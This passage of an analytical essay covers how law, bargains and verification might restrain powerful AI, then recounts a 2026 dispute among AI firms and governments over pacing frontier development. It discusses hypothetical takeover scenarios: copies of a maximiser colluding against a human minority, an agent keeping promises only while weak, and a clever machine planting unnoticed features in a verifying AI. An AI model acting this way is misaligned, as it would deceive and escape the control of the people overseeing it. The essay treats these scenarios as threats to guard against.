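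Grace at first doubted that law could protect humans from much stronger machines, then partly changed her mind. She argues that law works because a large group commits itself to siding with whoever is being robbed. A robber has to persuade most of the group to change sides at once, and anyone he approaches may report him. Those who might join him also have to consider that they might be next, because a majority that has plundered one minority can more easily plunder another. These reasons don't depend on kindness, so they could also restrain machines that lack it.

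Her argument holds only if no agent is stronger than all the others together and no obvious line separates possible victims from everyone else. If there is such a line, everyone on one side can expect the rest of that side to join in the plunder, and can expect it to stop at the line. She therefore warns against separate laws for humans and machines, and welcomes a wide variety of machines, including mixtures of human and machine.

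This is a reasonable defence of living alongside many different AIs under one law, but such a law gives much less protection against a paperclip maximiser that runs many copies of itself. The copies share one goal, so none of them has reason to report a plot or fear being the next victim. If they are the majority, the law can't restrain them. Living under a shared law is then a form of standing aside, even if the machine still obeys minor laws.

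A settlement also has to accommodate what both sides want. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, tailcalled suggested that humans and Babyeaters could each govern their own affairs if humans cared only about the abuse of human children. This would avoid a war by asking people to stop caring about the Babyeaters' victims, and many would call that standing aside. Tamsin Leake suggested giving a maximiser some paperclips, but no more than it would get if nobody could seize power by force. This is fairer than giving it a share based on its strength, but the maximiser would accept it only while it was too weak to take more.

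### Promises that nobody can check

All these bargains depend on what an agent will do once it can win, and its promises give little assurance unless someone can check them. Byrnes doubted, in his comments on Carlsmith's essay, that cooperation would last. He also pointed out a problem even for two AIs that want to be honest. One can send the other its program to read, but he didn't know how it could prove that it was really running that program.

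Shulman's jointly built third AI avoids this problem. He added that it could inspect each party's secrets and confirm its claims without revealing the secrets to the other. If the parties take turns handing over their resources in a hundred equal steps, a party that cheats gains about one per cent of the other's resources. Wei Dai remarked that Tim Freeman had proposed the idea earlier.

Humans would have to understand the third AI, and a machine much cleverer than the engineers might put something into the third AI's design that they don't notice. They could insist on a design simple enough to understand, but the third AI would then have to guard resources from an agent far more capable than itself. The arrangement might work with a moderately capable machine, and setting it up would be a good use of any time gained through containment, but it doesn't help people who can't tell whether the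 machine has handed over all its steel.

Byrnes and Shulman describe ways to make an agent's choice depend on ours, which sharing requires in Yudkowsky's dilemma. Without such a method, people can rely only on an agent's record, and a maximiser's good record is very weak evidence of how it will act.

### Refusing to build

The firm could have declined to design the machine. Nobody would then have had to drown, and nobody would have had to trust an agent's word. Once the machine is running, that option is gone, and the firm's responsibility for what it started may require it to act. Salib and Goldstein themselves think the best law would delay powerful AI agents until people could make them reliably safe. They propose rights because they doubt that such a ban would work worldwide.

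Refusing to build a destructive optimiser is an intervention if it prevents the machine from existing. If another firm builds the same machine next month, the firm that refused has avoided taking part but hasn't protected the valley. If it then makes no effort to stop its rival, it is standing aside.

Firms find it hard to hold back, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose two firms gain 60 each if both hold back and 50 each if both race. If only one races, it gains 100 and the other gains 20. If either or both race, there is the same chance *r* of a catastrophe, in which each firm gains nothing and loses 900. If its rival is racing, a firm does better on average by racing too, for any *r* below 100 per cent. If its rival is holding back, racing is worth 100 − 1,000*r* on average and holding back is worth 60, so the firm does better by holding back once *r* exceeds 4 per cent.

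Firms that think the danger is below 4 per cent are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if they think it is higher, each wants to hold back if the other does. A firm that puts the danger at 5 per cent has to be about 74 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, and one that puts it at 10 per cent has to be about 31 per cent sure. Better evidence of danger and better means of checking on rivals make it easier for firms to stop.

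### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures at the launch and noted that the same companies had been championing openness days earlier. The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

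The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could slow development alone. Fortune (2026) quoted their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, endorsed the request and wanted to go somewhat further. An earlier open letter, described in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, had gathered over 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

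Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had discussed the "need" to slow down. In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and then cooperation between countries. It also reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised to match that commitment.

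Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Reuters reported that the United States and China had agreed to talks on AI. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". As of 7 October the companies had no binding agreement on the pace of AI development.

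People who favour slowing down argue that competitive pressure can make each company move faster than it thinks wise. They also fear that AI systems will begin to improve their successors faster than people can check the results. A slower pace would give researchers time to learn how to contain such systems and verify what they will do. The July request is hard to oppose on grounds of cost, because building the means to slow down does not commit anyone to using them. The request's weakness is that governments could go on developing these tools until it was too late to use them.

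Opponents of a pause fear that if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the first very powerful system may come from someone who takes fewer precautions. A government might also worry that a rival would take the lead and use it to dominate the country militarily. A pause would delay medical advances as well. Opponents can use Zuckerberg's example to argue that a company can hold back a dangerous product without asking its competitors to stop.

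The fear of losing the lead is a good objection to pausing alone. It has less force against a joint pause that everyone can verify, since nobody gains ground, though governments would still have to worry about secret projects. The objection also assumes that whoever builds the system first can control it. If the system turns out to be a destructive optimiser, building it first brings no advantage. Someone who thinks this unlikely can reasonably care a great deal about who is ahead, but anyone who thinks it likely should worry more about whether anyone can make the other competitors stop.
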